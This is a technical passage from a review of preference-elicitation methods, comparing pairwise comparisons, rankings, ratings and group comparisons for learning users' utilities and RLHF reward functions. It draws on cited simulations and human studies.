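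The difficulty is that a series of cuts can keep slicing in nearly the same direction and leave a long, thin region of weights. Toubia and colleagues (2004) tried to prevent this by cutting through a central point, roughly across the longest axis of the remaining region. This polyhedral method performs well in practice, but nobody had proved that the region shrinks to a point. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions*, fix the directions in advance. Their method works in rounds:

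1. Find the smallest ball that contains the remaining weights.
2. Choose N − 1 cuts through its centre, all at right angles to one another.
3. For each cut, construct two options between which the user would be indifferent exactly on that surface, and ask for a comparison.
4. Discard the weights that the answers rule out, and start again.

For three or more objectives, each round reduces the ball's radius to at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)) times its previous value, which puts an upper limit on the number of questions. The table shows this limit for a system that starts with all non-negative weights and stops when no two remaining candidates are more than 0.1 apart. The right-hand column shows a lower limit for any scheme of yes-or-no questions, derived from the number of regions of that size needed to fill the space.

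| Objectives | Questions that are always enough for the 2026 method | Fewest that any scheme could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | 80 | 11 |
| 10 | 450 | 19 |

The upper limit grows roughly with the square of the number of objectives, while the bound Shao and colleagues proved for comparisons with an idle robot grows only slightly faster than linearly. The figure of 450 is probably very pessimistic, since Wei and colleagues report that their method converges about as fast as the older one in simulations with linear utility. They also concede that a full round of N − 1 cuts may remove less per question than cuts chosen one at a time.

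Two assumptions limit the method's use for choosing among learned policies. It assumes every answer is correct, so a single wrong answer permanently rules out the true weights. It also assumes that options can be constructed as needed, but the delivery robot has only four policies, and comparing them can divide the range of w at only five points. The second limit does no harm here, because the ranking of the four policies stays the same between neighboring points.

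### The same cut can be worth twice as much

Many different pairs of options produce the same cut. Wei and colleagues note that multiplying all the differences between two options by a constant leaves the cut unchanged, and they advise choosing the version that people find easiest to compare. The size of the differences matters a great deal, except for users who never make errors.

The pairs B–C and A–D both split the range of w at 1/2, and a question about either pair yields exactly one bit if the user never errs. But the utility gap between A and D is 2w − 1, while the gap between B and C is 0.3 times that. Under the probit model from the previous section with σ = 0.1, the B–C question yields 0.41 bits and the A–D question yields 0.82. A user with w = 0.6 picks the right policy 92% of the time when asked about A and D, but 66% of the time when asked about B and C.

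This suggests opening with a choice between extremes, even if the user is unlikely to want either in the end. But the calculation assumes that σ is the same for both pairs. Choosing between a fast, dangerous robot and a slow, safe one involves much more conflict than choosing between two compromises, and if that conflict makes people's judgements noisier, the advantage shrinks.

Errors also reduce the information in a weight statement. If the error is normally distributed, the statement provides about 2.4 bits when the standard deviation is 0.05 and about 1.5 bits when it is 0.1.

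### Two ratings or one comparison

A user who has looked at two policies can rate each one or say which is better. Ratings contain more detail but may be noisier. How much noisier can they be before it is better to ask for a comparison?

Suppose the two policies are nearly equal and the system wants to estimate the difference between their utilities. Let each rating equal the policy's utility plus a normal error with standard deviation σᵣ. Subtracting one rating from the other gives an estimate with variance 2σᵣ², so its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is

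precision from two ratings = 1 / (2σᵣ²)

For the comparison, take the probit model with its error σ. The precision that one answer contributes is the squared slope of its probability curve divided by the variance of the answer. For equal policies the slope is 1/√(2π) divided by √2 σ, and the variance of a fifty-fifty answer is 1/4. This gives

precision from one comparison = (2/π) × 1 / (2σ²)

If the user could report the sensed difference itself, the precision would be 1/(2σ²). Reporting only the sign of the difference reduces the precision to 2/π of that, or about 64%. The two ratings therefore give more information about the pair whenever σᵣ² is less than (π/2)σ², which means the rating noise σᵣ can be up to about 1.25 times the noise σ in the judgements behind a comparison.

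This counts two ratings against one comparison, so both involve the same two viewings. If each answer counts as one question, the threshold is 0.89σ with only two policies. It rises to 1.09σ with four and approaches 1.25σ with many, because the system can compare each rating with those of all the other policies.

The result also assumes a fine rating scale. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows only whether the policy met the user's standard. It keeps at most 64% of the information in the judgement, so the threshold for a pair of thumbs ratings falls from 1.25σ to σ. Even that threshold requires both policies to be close to the user's standard and the system to know where that standard is.

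Ratings become less informative when a user's standard shifts between them, because half the variance of that shift counts as extra rating noise. If the user rates everything half a point higher today, the difference between two of today's ratings is unaffected. For a user with σᵣ = σ, ratings lose their advantage over comparisons once the standard typically moves by more than 1.07σ between the two ratings. With σ = 0.1 and a standard that takes a random step of 0.03 after every rating, that happens when the ratings are 13 or more steps apart. Ratings given back to back are safe, but a rating from last week may be less informative than a new comparison. Comparisons avoid the problem because any shift in the standard affects both policies equally.

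**Policies that are far apart.** The 64% applies only to near-equal policies. For the user with w = 0.55 and σ = 0.1, comparing B with C still keeps 63%, but comparing B with D keeps only 26%, because the user nearly always prefers B and the system learns little about the size of the gap. For B and D, ratings are more precise than comparisons until their noise reaches 1.95σ. One comparison is still enough to rule out D, since it shows that D is worse with 94% reliability. But if the system has to sort through many policies, a rating places D relative to all of them at once. This fits Goldberger and Rudi's view that a few ratings can identify the promising options with little effort.

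### What workers' scores and comparisons looked like

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives a general version of this trade-off. The errors from scores and comparisons depend in the same way on the number of answers and the number of items, so for a given number of answers, the better format depends only on the noise in each and how widely the items are spread. The paper's constants leave a large range undecided. With the explicit figures that Shah and colleagues gave a year earlier, and items that are close together, scores are sure to have the lower worst-case error only if their noise variance is below 0.0002 times that of comparisons. Comparisons are sure to have the lower error only if the noise variance of scores is more than 80 times their own. The threshold derived above lies inside that range, and the 2015 paper leaves the exact dividing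 line to future work. It also confirms that wide spreads make comparisons less accurate. If there is no limit on how far apart the items can be, there is no limit on the worst-case error from comparisons, because the system would have to estimate probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1.

Their experiments measured the noise directly. In each of seven tasks, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either typed a number for every item or saw the items in pairs and picked the larger. To compare the two, Shah and colleagues turned consecutive scores by the same worker into a comparison and counted how often it was wrong. Two of the tasks, on advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answers. The other five did:

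| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |

Comparisons produced fewer errors in all five tasks. On the taglines, where Shah and colleagues could only measure disagreement between workers, comparisons did slightly worse, with 44% disagreement against 42%. The 2014 version of the paper reported that comparisons did better on all seven tasks and listed the error for scored distances as 46% instead of 20%, so small differences in this table are weak evidence.

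The times are for a whole task, and a worker who compares items in pairs gives only about half as many answers as one who scores each item. Across the seven tasks, comparing took between 44% and 73% as long as scoring. A single comparison therefore took between about the same time as a single score and about one and a half times as long. Comparing was faster overall because each answer covered two items.

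If all pairs within a task had the same true gap, the error rates would imply that scoring was between 1.13 times (distances) and 1.63 times (circles) as noisy as comparing. The threshold of 1.25 falls within this range, so neither format is clearly more informative per pair of items. Comparing is faster, which lowers the threshold per minute to between 0.83 and 0.97 on these five tasks and makes comparisons more informative per minute on all of them. This check is rough because the true gaps varied, which probably makes the real noise ratios higher and the case for comparisons stronger.

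Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time, for three of the tasks. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. The errors were 0.444 and 0.508 for piano notes, and nearly equal for spelling (0.358 and 0.350). Comparisons gave a more accurate estimated order in all three tasks. Single workers' distance scores put consecutive items in the right order 80% of the time, yet the order estimated from five workers' scores had almost no correlation with the true one (0.085, where 1 is a perfect match). A plausible explanation is that people who type distances use very different scales, so one worker's large numbers outweigh the rest. A robot with a single user doesn't have this problem. The tasks were also mostly about facts, and a person who can't judge the distance between two cities may still have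 a steady sense of how much they like a policy.

### What a ranking loses when the system splits it into pairs

The bit counts above for rankings apply when the system interprets each ranking as a single answer. Many systems instead split each ranking into pairs, including the one used to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model whose trainers ranked several responses to each prompt. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses what is lost by splitting rankings, assuming that utility is linear in known features and that rankings of K options follow the Plackett-Luce model. It compares an estimator that maximises the probability of the whole rankings with one that treats each ranking as K(K − 1)/2 separate Bradley-Terry comparisons.

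Both estimators converge to the true weights as the number of rankings grows, but the one that uses whole rankings has lower variance in the long run. It also had lower error in simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, and the gap was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four. The guarantees for limited data instead favor the other estimator, because the bound for whole rankings contains an extra factor of K⁴. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof.

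When the options have equal utility, the variance formulas are simple enough to work out by hand. The table shows how many separately asked comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, one ranking is worth.

| Options ranked | Value as a whole ranking | Value after splitting | What the system believes after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 comparisons | 3.6 comparisons | 6 comparisons |
| 9 | 12.3 comparisons | 10.8 comparisons | 36 comparisons |

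Splitting wastes 6% of the information in a ranking of four and 12% in a ranking of nine, which is an acceptable loss in exchange for simpler software. The last column shows a more serious problem. A system that treats the pairs as independent wrongly counts each one as new evidence. If a ranking places B above C and C above D, it must also place B above D, so the third pair adds nothing. Even pairs that don't follow from each other are related. Among three equally good policies, A beats C half the time, but once A has beaten B in the same ranking, the chance rises to two-thirds, because a user who happens to overrate A at that moment overrates it against both B and C.

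Zhu and colleagues' formula for the split estimator shows the effect exactly, with one term for how much the estimate would vary if the pairs were independent and another for how much the answers really vary from ranking to ranking. When the K options in a ranking are equally good, the real variance is (K + 1)/3 times the variance calculated by assuming independence. A 95% interval based on that assumption would contain the true value only 87% of the time for split rankings of four options, and only 72% for rankings of nine. Collecting more rankings doesn't help, because both variances shrink in the same proportion. Giving each pair a weight of 3/(K + 1) would correct the intervals in this special case. Using the probability of the whole ranking corrects them in general, provided that the Plackett-Luce model is right. That model assumes people order the bottom of a list as carefully as the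 top, an assumption tested in a later section.

An overconfident system stops asking too early. It also chooses badly if it relies on its intervals to avoid options it knows little about. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated utility gives an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the system collects. Choosing by a cautious lower estimate brings the loss towards zero, but the estimate isn't cautious enough if the interval it is based on is too narrow.

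Zintgraf and colleagues' model takes nine neighbouring pairs from a ranking of ten but 24 pairs from a clustering of ten, which distorts the evidence in a different way. A ranking of ten has 3,628,800 possible outcomes and so can carry up to 21.8 bits, while a clustering into one best, four good and five bad has 1,260 and can carry at most 10.3. At up to one bit per pair, the model can treat a clustering as carrying more than twice the information it could contain, and a ranking as carrying less than half of its maximum.

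Using only neighbours also biases the estimates, because two policies are more likely to be ranked next to each other when the user's momentary impressions of them were close. For example, suppose the Plackett-Luce model gives the best of three policies a 2/3 chance of beating either of the others in a separate comparison. In full rankings where the best policy and a given other policy are neighbours, the best one is on top only 5/8 of the time. A model trained on neighbouring pairs would therefore underestimate the differences between the policies, and collecting more rankings would not correct this.

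## Comparisons of formats with simulated users

A simulated user is a program that answers questions according to a utility function that the experimenter wrote. Because the experimenter knows this function, they can calculate exactly how good the chosen policy is for that user. With a real person, they can't know how much a bad question reduced the person's utility. Experimenters can also repeat a test with simulated users hundreds of times without tiring participants.

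The experimenter also has to decide what mistakes the simulated user makes. According to *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, several earlier studies used only an ideal teacher who always prefers the clip with the higher reward. The benchmark adds flawed teachers, including one who chooses by the Bradley-Terry model and one who gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability. Others skip a question when both clips are poor, or call two similar clips equal. A short-sighted teacher gives less weight to earlier steps in a clip. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the first step of a 50-step clip counts 0.6% as much as the last.

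All these flaws concern pairwise comparisons. To compare formats, an experimenter must also decide how error-prone a ranking or a rating is relative to a pairwise comparison, and that decision can determine which format performs best.

### Adding one policy at a time

The simulation by Zintgraf and colleagues creates a new random user and a new random Pareto front with five objectives for every run. The user's utility is

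u(v) = w₁f₁(v₁) + w₂f₂(v₂) + … + w₅f₅(v₅)

where the weights sum to one and each f is a random increasing curve from 0 to 1. Some curves are stacks of up to ten S-shaped steps, which suit a user who mainly wants each objective to pass certain levels. Others are cubics that rise, flatten out and rise again. Since the five contributions simply add up, none of these users judges a policy by its worst score, as one of the delivery robot's users did.

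The system models the utility function with the Gaussian process described earlier. It picks the first two policies at random, then repeatedly adds the policy with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far. In the pairwise format, the user compares the new policy with the winner of the previous comparison. In the other three formats, the user fits it into a ranking, clustering or top-rank list of every policy seen so far, and the system extracts the implied pairwise comparisons. From a top-rank list, the system also infers that the last ranked policy beats every unranked one.

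To answer a query, the program adds a normally distributed error to each policy's utility and sorts the results. For clusterings it uses K-means, an algorithm that puts each number in the group with the nearest average. Zintgraf and colleagues call this choice somewhat arbitrary, because researchers don't agree on how people form clusters.

The simulated users' errors had standard deviations of 0.01 or 0.1, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. If two policies differ in utility by 0.03, a user with the smaller error picks the better one 98% of the time, and a user with the larger error 58% of the time.

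Averaged over 100 runs, pairwise comparison did worst at both noise levels. It improved more slowly per query and levelled off at a lower utility, and the gap was wider when noise was high. Full ranking generally did best, but its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant at the higher noise level. Pairwise comparison also did worst when the system used the fact that utility rises with every objective. Using this fact improved results, most of all when the system dropped the linear starting function after five queries and kept the virtual comparisons throughout.

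### How many judgements a ranking query contains

This result compares the formats by query, but a query takes much more work in some of the four formats than in others. Zintgraf and colleagues describe this difference inconsistently. They write that ranking produces as many comparisons as the pairwise format when they introduce the formats, but that the pairwise format has the fewest when they discuss the results. The table shows the counts that follow from their procedures after ten queries, when the user has seen eleven policies.

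| Format | Judgements of a policy, repeats included | Pairs in the tenth answer | Pairs in all ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Ranking | 65 | 10 | 55 |
| Top-rank | 65 | 10 | 55 |
| Clustering, two groups | 65 | 10 to 30 | 55 to 125 |

The two formats have equal numbers of pairs if the system uses only the latest ranking, since the tenth ranking contains ten pairs and ten pairwise queries also give ten. But Zintgraf and colleagues say that they keep earlier answers in the data, which would give ranking 55 pairs. If the system drops exact repeats, an error-free ranker provides between 10 and 19 different pairs, because each new item creates two new pairs if it lands in the middle of the list and one if it lands at either end. The paper's text does not make clear which count applies to the experiment, but the code released with it should.

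The treatment of noise matters more than the bookkeeping. In every round, the program draws a new error for every policy in the ranking, so by the tenth query it has compared the first two policies ten times. This repetition improves accuracy. If a single comparison is right 58% of the time, the majority of nine independent comparisons is right 70% of the time.

A person who adds an eleventh policy to a list of ten will probably place it without reconsidering the other ten, so any earlier mistakes will remain. The simulation therefore gives ranking, clustering and top-rank repeated judgements of the same policies, which real users would provide only with extra effort. These help most when each judgement is noisy, which is also where pairwise comparison fell furthest behind. As a rough guide, 65 judgements give as much total precision as 20 judgements if each of the 65 has 1.8 times the error.

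This can't explain ranking's whole lead, because pairwise comparison also lost when the noise was low and repeats added little. In that setting, the winner of a chain of comparisons is nearly always the best policy the user has seen, so the same policy tops the ranking. Ranking can then do better only by helping the system choose better new policies to show the user.

Zintgraf and colleagues propose this explanation themselves. They plot the learned utility for two random users with two objectives. With rankings, the model follows the true utility along the whole front, whereas with comparisons it finds a near-optimal policy but provides little information about the others. Two plots are only an illustration, but the explanation is plausible because a ranking of eleven policies can carry up to 25 bits of information, while ten comparisons can carry at most ten.

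They also argue that the number of comparisons cannot be the only cause, because the other formats level off at a higher utility rather than just reaching the same utility sooner. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the low plateau may come from the pairwise procedure's elimination rule and not from the pairwise question itself. The winner always stays and the loser drops out, so one unlucky answer can remove the best policy from the sequence of comparisons. The simulation doesn't include a pairwise system that can repeat a comparison or compare any two policies, which would be harder for ranking to beat.

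So the simulation is good evidence that the system learns more per query from ranking than from the other formats, but not that it learns more per judgement or per minute. When people used the system for one minute per format, they reached a similar utility with every format.

### Comparing clips in groups

The simulation in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, shows the effect of counting pairs unusually clearly. Their system learns a reward function from comparisons of short clips and then trains a policy to maximise that reward, rather than choosing among finished policies. The simulated user knows the true reward, which is also used to evaluate the finished policy.

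The comparisons used three kinds of simulated user. The pairwise user judges two clips that the system selects because its three reward models disagree most about them. The groupwise user judges two groups of up to eight clips each, which the system also selects, and prefers the group with the higher average reward. The interactive user also compares groups but chooses them itself, covering the range from bad to good behaviour evenly. The groupwise and interactive users both skip a question if the rewards in the two groups overlap too much.

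The system draws max(m, n) pairs from groups of m and n clips, so two groups of eight give eight pairs. An earlier system by other researchers used all 64 possible pairs. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried that, the resulting policies often got stuck in local optima.

The table shows the average and standard deviation of the finished policies' true reward over five runs. Higher rewards are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

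| Task | Pairwise | Groupwise | Interactive groupwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 ± 471 | 1,754 ± 851 | 2,053 ± 443 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 ± 195 | 1,372 ± 799 | 1,269 ± 1,583 |
| Walker | 92 ± 155 | 118 ± 268 | 603 ± 642 |
| Reacher | −280 ± 110 | −239 ± 78 | −202 ± 49 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 ± 389 | 18,363 ± 263 | 18,259 ± 261 |
| GridWorld | 762 ± 85 | 712 ± 23 | 770 ± 31 |

To combine the tasks, Kompatscher and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the runs lay between 0 and 1. On this scale, the groupwise average was 41.3% above the pairwise average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The interactive average was significantly higher than the pairwise average, by 69.34% (p = 0.009). These percentages deserve little weight because they depend on the rescaled measure's arbitrary zero point. Before rescaling, the interactive user's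 advantage over the pairwise user was about 1% in MountainCar and GridWorld but more than sixfold in Walker, where the pairwise policies hardly worked.

The simulated users also supplied different numbers of pairs, averaging 400 for the pairwise user, 690 for the interactive user and 1,209 for the groupwise user. Kompatscher and colleagues therefore repeated the whole experiment with equal numbers of pairs. The average rescaled reward was then 0.582 for pairwise, −0.003 for groupwise and 0.920 for interactive. Plain groupwise comparison was now significantly worse than pairwise comparison (p = 0.035), and the interactive user's lead over the pairwise user was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

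A pair from a group comparison is probably less useful than a pair the user judged directly, for two reasons. First, eight pairs from one answer all repeat a single opinion. Second, some of those pairs are wrong even when the opinion is right, because a good group can contain a bad clip. If the average rewards of two groups differ by one standard deviation of the rewards inside each group, about 24% of randomly drawn pairs are in the wrong order. The rule for skipping overlapping groups removes the worst of these cases.

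Kompatscher and colleagues call the equal-pairs test unrealistic, since the point of groups is to collect more pairs. But the test is fair in another respect, because it also holds the number of clips equal when the groups are the same size. Two groups of eight contain sixteen clips and give eight pairs, which is two clips per pair, the same as in a pairwise comparison. Plain groupwise comparison then has an advantage only if people can take in a group of similar clips faster than the same clips in pairs, which may well be true but can't be shown in a simulation.

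Both −0.003 and 0.920 come from group comparisons, and the gap between them is larger than any difference between pairs and groups. The gap is mainly due to who chose the groups. The interactive user chose them by looking up their true average rewards, whereas a real user would have to find a good spread of behaviour by browsing.

Group comparisons also produced slightly fewer wrong answers in the simulation. This is because each clip is assumed to have an independent error, and averaging eight such errors cuts the standard deviation to about a third. A person who finds eight clips confusing might make larger errors.

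### Ratings with the same noise as comparisons

The simulations discussed so far leave out ratings. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, simulates ratings and five other kinds of feedback: pairwise comparisons, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of bad behaviour, scores for a type of situation and action, and comparisons between two such types. The study covers ten environments, most of them robot movement and driving tasks, and each set of feedback contains 10,000 clips or situation types.

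The simulated rater divides the range of total rewards into ten equal intervals and gives each clip a score from 1 to 10. The simulated comparer prefers the clip with the higher reward and skips pairs with nearly equal rewards. When neither made mistakes, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Scores and comparisons of situation types generally gave the best results. Metz and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the assumption that comparisons are superior.

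They then added noise on a comparable scale to all six kinds. In two robot tasks for which they show the effect, the reward functions learned from ratings and from comparisons drifted further from the true reward than those learned from scores of situation types. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections. Reward functions that tracked the true reward more closely did not reliably train better policies, so formats can rank differently on the two measures.

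The shared noise level makes this a clean comparison of learning methods, but it excludes the main objection to ratings, which is that people rate less consistently than they compare. Roughly equal noise keeps ratings below the threshold of about 1.25 derived earlier, so they start with an advantage over comparisons of similar policies. The simulated rater also never becomes stricter, because the borders between the ten scores are fixed. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise is simple and recommend measuring realistic values with people. Their budget is also thousands of questions, while a user choosing a robot might answer 20.

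### Learning from ratings by ranking them

Rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a reward function entirely on grades such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their method needs fixed borders between the grades and pulls the predicted reward of every clip towards the middle of its grade. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, remove both requirements. Their method, R4, repeats four steps:

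1. Draw one clip from each grade.
2. Predict the total reward of each clip.
3. Rank the clips by predicted reward, using a smoothed form of sorting that lets the system calculate how to improve the predictions.
4. Penalise the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade.

Suppose three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0, and their predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1. The penalty is (1² + 0² + 1²)/3 = 0.67, and the system adjusts the reward function to raise the first clip's predicted rank and lower the third's.

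Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the grades contain no errors, the reward functions with the lowest penalty are exactly those that place every clip above all clips with lower grades. As with clusterings, the order within a grade is left undetermined. If the grades contain errors, the method fits each clip's average grade instead, and it still recovers the right order if better clips get higher grades on average. A user who always avoids the extreme grades doesn't prevent this, but a user who grades an excellent clip "good" half the time and "bad" the other half does, because the clip's average grade is then the same as that of a clip always graded "neutral". This analysis ignores the randomness in drawing the clips.

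The simulated rater made no mistakes. In all three tasks with a fixed set of ratings, R4 learned faster or reached a higher reward than the method of White and colleagues (p < 0.03). Kharyal and colleagues also compared R4 with that method and three others that learn from pairwise comparisons, on six tasks in which the system asked for feedback during training. R4 matched or beat all four methods in every task. It learned significantly faster than all of them in three tasks and reached a significantly higher final reward in four.

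The budget counted one rated clip as equal to one comparison of two clips, so the comparison methods had feedback on twice as many clips and still did no better. However, an error-free rating with five equally common grades carries 2.3 bits of information, while an error-free comparison carries at most one. The methods also differed in clip selection and feedback timing. Kharyal and colleagues found that the comparison methods did worse on R4's feedback schedule, so they ran each method with its own best settings. One of the methods that R4 beat also learns from ratings, so the results depend on the learning method as well as the format.

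They also collected ratings from eight people, who rated quite differently from the program. The participants used between 4 and 12 grades, used some grades only once, and often gave different grades to clips with similar true rewards. Even so, in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ones. The participants had received guidance on what counts as good behaviour, which probably brought their ratings closer to the true reward. Tests with people should be more common. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review by Muslimani and Taylor, which found that fewer than half of the preference-based methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their inventors.

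### Noise and effort as inputs

A format can win or lose a simulation purely because of the noise level the experimenter assigns to it. *QUIVER* (2026), a method for multi-objective optimisation, makes this easy to see because it sets the noise separately for two formats. One is the pairwise comparison. In the other, the user adjusts one objective until two options seem equally good. For the delivery robot, the system could ask how much extra speed policy C would need to be as good as B. In *QUIVER*'s model, the answer is

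adjustment = (u(B) − u(C)) / (weight of speed) + error

For the user with w = 0.55, the exact answer is 0.03/0.55, or about 0.055, and no other w gives that answer. How many comparisons of B and C one adjustment is worth depends on the standard deviation of the error. With the comparison noise used earlier (β = 12), the exchange rate is as follows:

| Error in the adjustment | Comparisons of equal value |
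|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 |
| 0.10 | 8 |
| 0.28 | 1 |

The simulation cannot determine which row is right or which formats take more effort. *QUIVER* treats adjustments as more informative but more demanding, and guesses about effort can be wrong. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues rated the mental effort of ranking at 2.25 on average and that of pairwise comparison at 2.75, although a full ranking might be expected to take more effort.

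These simulated users also don't get tired. Their answers are no noisier at the end of a session than at the start, and they place the worst policy in a list as accurately as the best. An experimenter could program fatigue, but would need to know how quickly it sets in for each format. It would be more practical to add noise to the answers in the winning format until its lead disappears, and report that noise level. Experiments with people could then test whether real users' answers are less noisy than that.

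## Experiments in which people are given the preferences to express

Simulated users make only the mistakes that a programmer gives them. Testing real people can reveal other mistakes, but if participants answer according to their own tastes, the experimenter can't tell a mistake from an unusual taste. The experimenter can instead assign the preferences, for example by describing a fictional job seeker and asking participants to answer on that person's behalf. Because the experimenter wrote the utility function behind the description, they can score the final choice exactly. The experimenter can also time participants and ask how hard the task was.

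The drawback of this design is that participants never have to work out what they want. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, divide a value judgement into comprehending the information, understanding the right trade-offs and expressing them. Their experiments focus on the last stage, so they regard the accuracy they measured as an upper bound. When people express their own preferences, accuracy may fall further below that bound for some formats than for others. Someone buying a delivery robot may discover what they want by seeing several policies side by side, which would favour ranking, but a participant whose preferences come from written instructions doesn't get that benefit.

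The form of the instructions also affects the results. If they give speed a weight of 55% and safety 45%, a participant asked to state weights directly can copy those numbers without error. Describing the preferences in words avoids this problem, but participants may misinterpret the description, which makes whichever format they are using look less accurate.

### Choosing a job for someone else

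Zintgraf and colleagues recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose among 50 randomly generated job offers. Each offer had a salary, a number of days per week at home and a probation period in months. The researchers wrote a utility function over these three attributes and described it in simple words as a persona. Each worker spent one minute each on pairwise comparison, ranking and clustering, in random order. The first question always showed two offers with low utility, and the system's Gaussian process picked a new offer for each later question. Afterwards the workers filled in a survey.

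| | Pairwise comparison | Ranking | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in one minute | About 15 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| Seconds per answer | 4 | 6 to 7.5 | 6 to 7.5 |
| Utility reached | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Effort | Mostly acceptable | Mostly acceptable, "too much" slightly more often | Mostly acceptable |
| Felt that the system understood them | Most often | Less often | Less often |
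| Wanted as a decision-making tool | In between | Placed first most often and last least often | Placed lowest |

Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the workers liked ranking because it gave them more control and let them compare each new job with earlier ones on the screen. The researchers had expected clustering to be the easiest and most popular format, and they have no good explanation for its failure. One possibility is that the border between "good" and "bad" kept moving. The first two jobs were deliberately poor, so a job that looked good in the second round could easily look bad by the eighth, and the worker had to sort it again.

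The workers felt understood most often with the pairwise format, although it didn't lead them to better jobs. They saw more new offers in the minute with this format, which may have made the system's progress easier to notice. A user's impression of being understood is poor evidence that a system has found the right policy.

### Why ranking lost its lead

In the simulation, ranking reached a higher utility per query than pairwise comparison. With people, the two formats performed similarly at each step, so the extra pairwise answers can't explain why ranking lost its advantage. At least three differences between the experiments could explain the loss.

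The simulated users re-evaluated every policy in each round, which favoured ranking. A worker with six seconds per answer probably inserted the new job into the list without reordering the rest, so ranking lost that benefit.

The task was also easier. The simulated users chose from Pareto fronts with five objectives, while the workers chose from random offers with three attributes. If the attributes were independent, only about 11 of the 50 offers would be on the Pareto front, and many questions would have had an obvious answer. Even a system that added offers at random would have done fairly well, which leaves little room for one format to beat another. Among the 48 offers other than the two poor starting ones, the best offer it added would on average rank third after 15 pairwise questions, and fifth or sixth after 8 to 10 rankings.

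Finally, some workers may have misunderstood the persona. A worker who mistakenly thinks the job seeker cares mainly about salary will end up with the wrong job in every format, and such errors reduce the differences between the formats' average utilities.

The first explanation is probably the most important, because the simulation gave ranking an advantage that real users would not. Researchers could check this by simulating the same 50 offers with users who keep their earlier order. If ranking still won clearly, the easy task could not be the reason for the tie.

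### Two experts in Amsterdam and one engineer at Instagram

Zintgraf and colleagues then tried pairwise comparison and ranking on a real decision. Two experts from the municipality of Amsterdam used their own preferences to choose among the 75 undominated traffic-control settings mentioned earlier. The 11 objectives covered delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic during a simulated two-hour rush period in one of the city's busiest areas. The experts had no time limit and stopped when they were satisfied.

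| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Pairwise, then ranking | Ranking, then pairwise |
| Pairwise questions | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |
| Seconds per pairwise question | 11 | 8 |
| Seconds per ranking question | 13 | 31 |
| Preferred format | Ranking | Ranking |

Both experts spent 2.4 times as long on their first format as on their second. They used the formats in opposite orders, which suggests that order affected the time greatly and format hardly at all. After allowing for order, a ranking took about twice as long as a pairwise question, but the experts needed about half as many rankings as pairwise questions.

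Both experts settled on the same setting when they used ranking, but chose different ones when they used pairwise comparison. This is weak evidence for ranking, because two experts who each picked at random from five acceptable settings would agree one time in five. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since experts who disagree about how long cars should wait ought to choose different settings, and nobody knows these experts' true utility functions. Both experts preferred ranking, but that is equally weak evidence. A 95% confidence interval for two out of two extends down to 16%, so most traffic experts might still prefer pairwise questions. The trial does show that experts can work through a choice with 11 objectives in a few minutes, and that these two found the tool useful.

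Lin, Obeng and Bakshy (2020), in *Preference Learning for Real-World Multi-Objective Decision Making*, tested one machine-learning engineer at Instagram, who used their own preferences to compare results of past experiments, each with five outcomes. All the questions were pairwise, so the study can't compare formats, but it shows how researchers evaluate a utility model when they don't know the right answers. They leave out one comparison, fit the model to the others and check whether it predicts the missing answer.

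When the engineer compared randomly chosen results, a linear model and a Gaussian process each predicted 90% of the answers. The engineer said many of these comparisons were unrealistic because both options were bad, so Lin and colleagues collected 119 more, this time between near-optimal results. On these, the linear model predicted 82% of the answers and the Gaussian process 87%, a difference of about six answers. Models trained on the random results did only slightly better than chance on the near-optimal ones. This suggests that a system that has to choose from a Pareto front should avoid using the user's time on easy questions about poor options.

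This check measures how predictable a person is. If the engineer always overreacted to a bad score on one outcome, the model would learn to predict the overreaction, and its accuracy would look excellent.

### Which way people err

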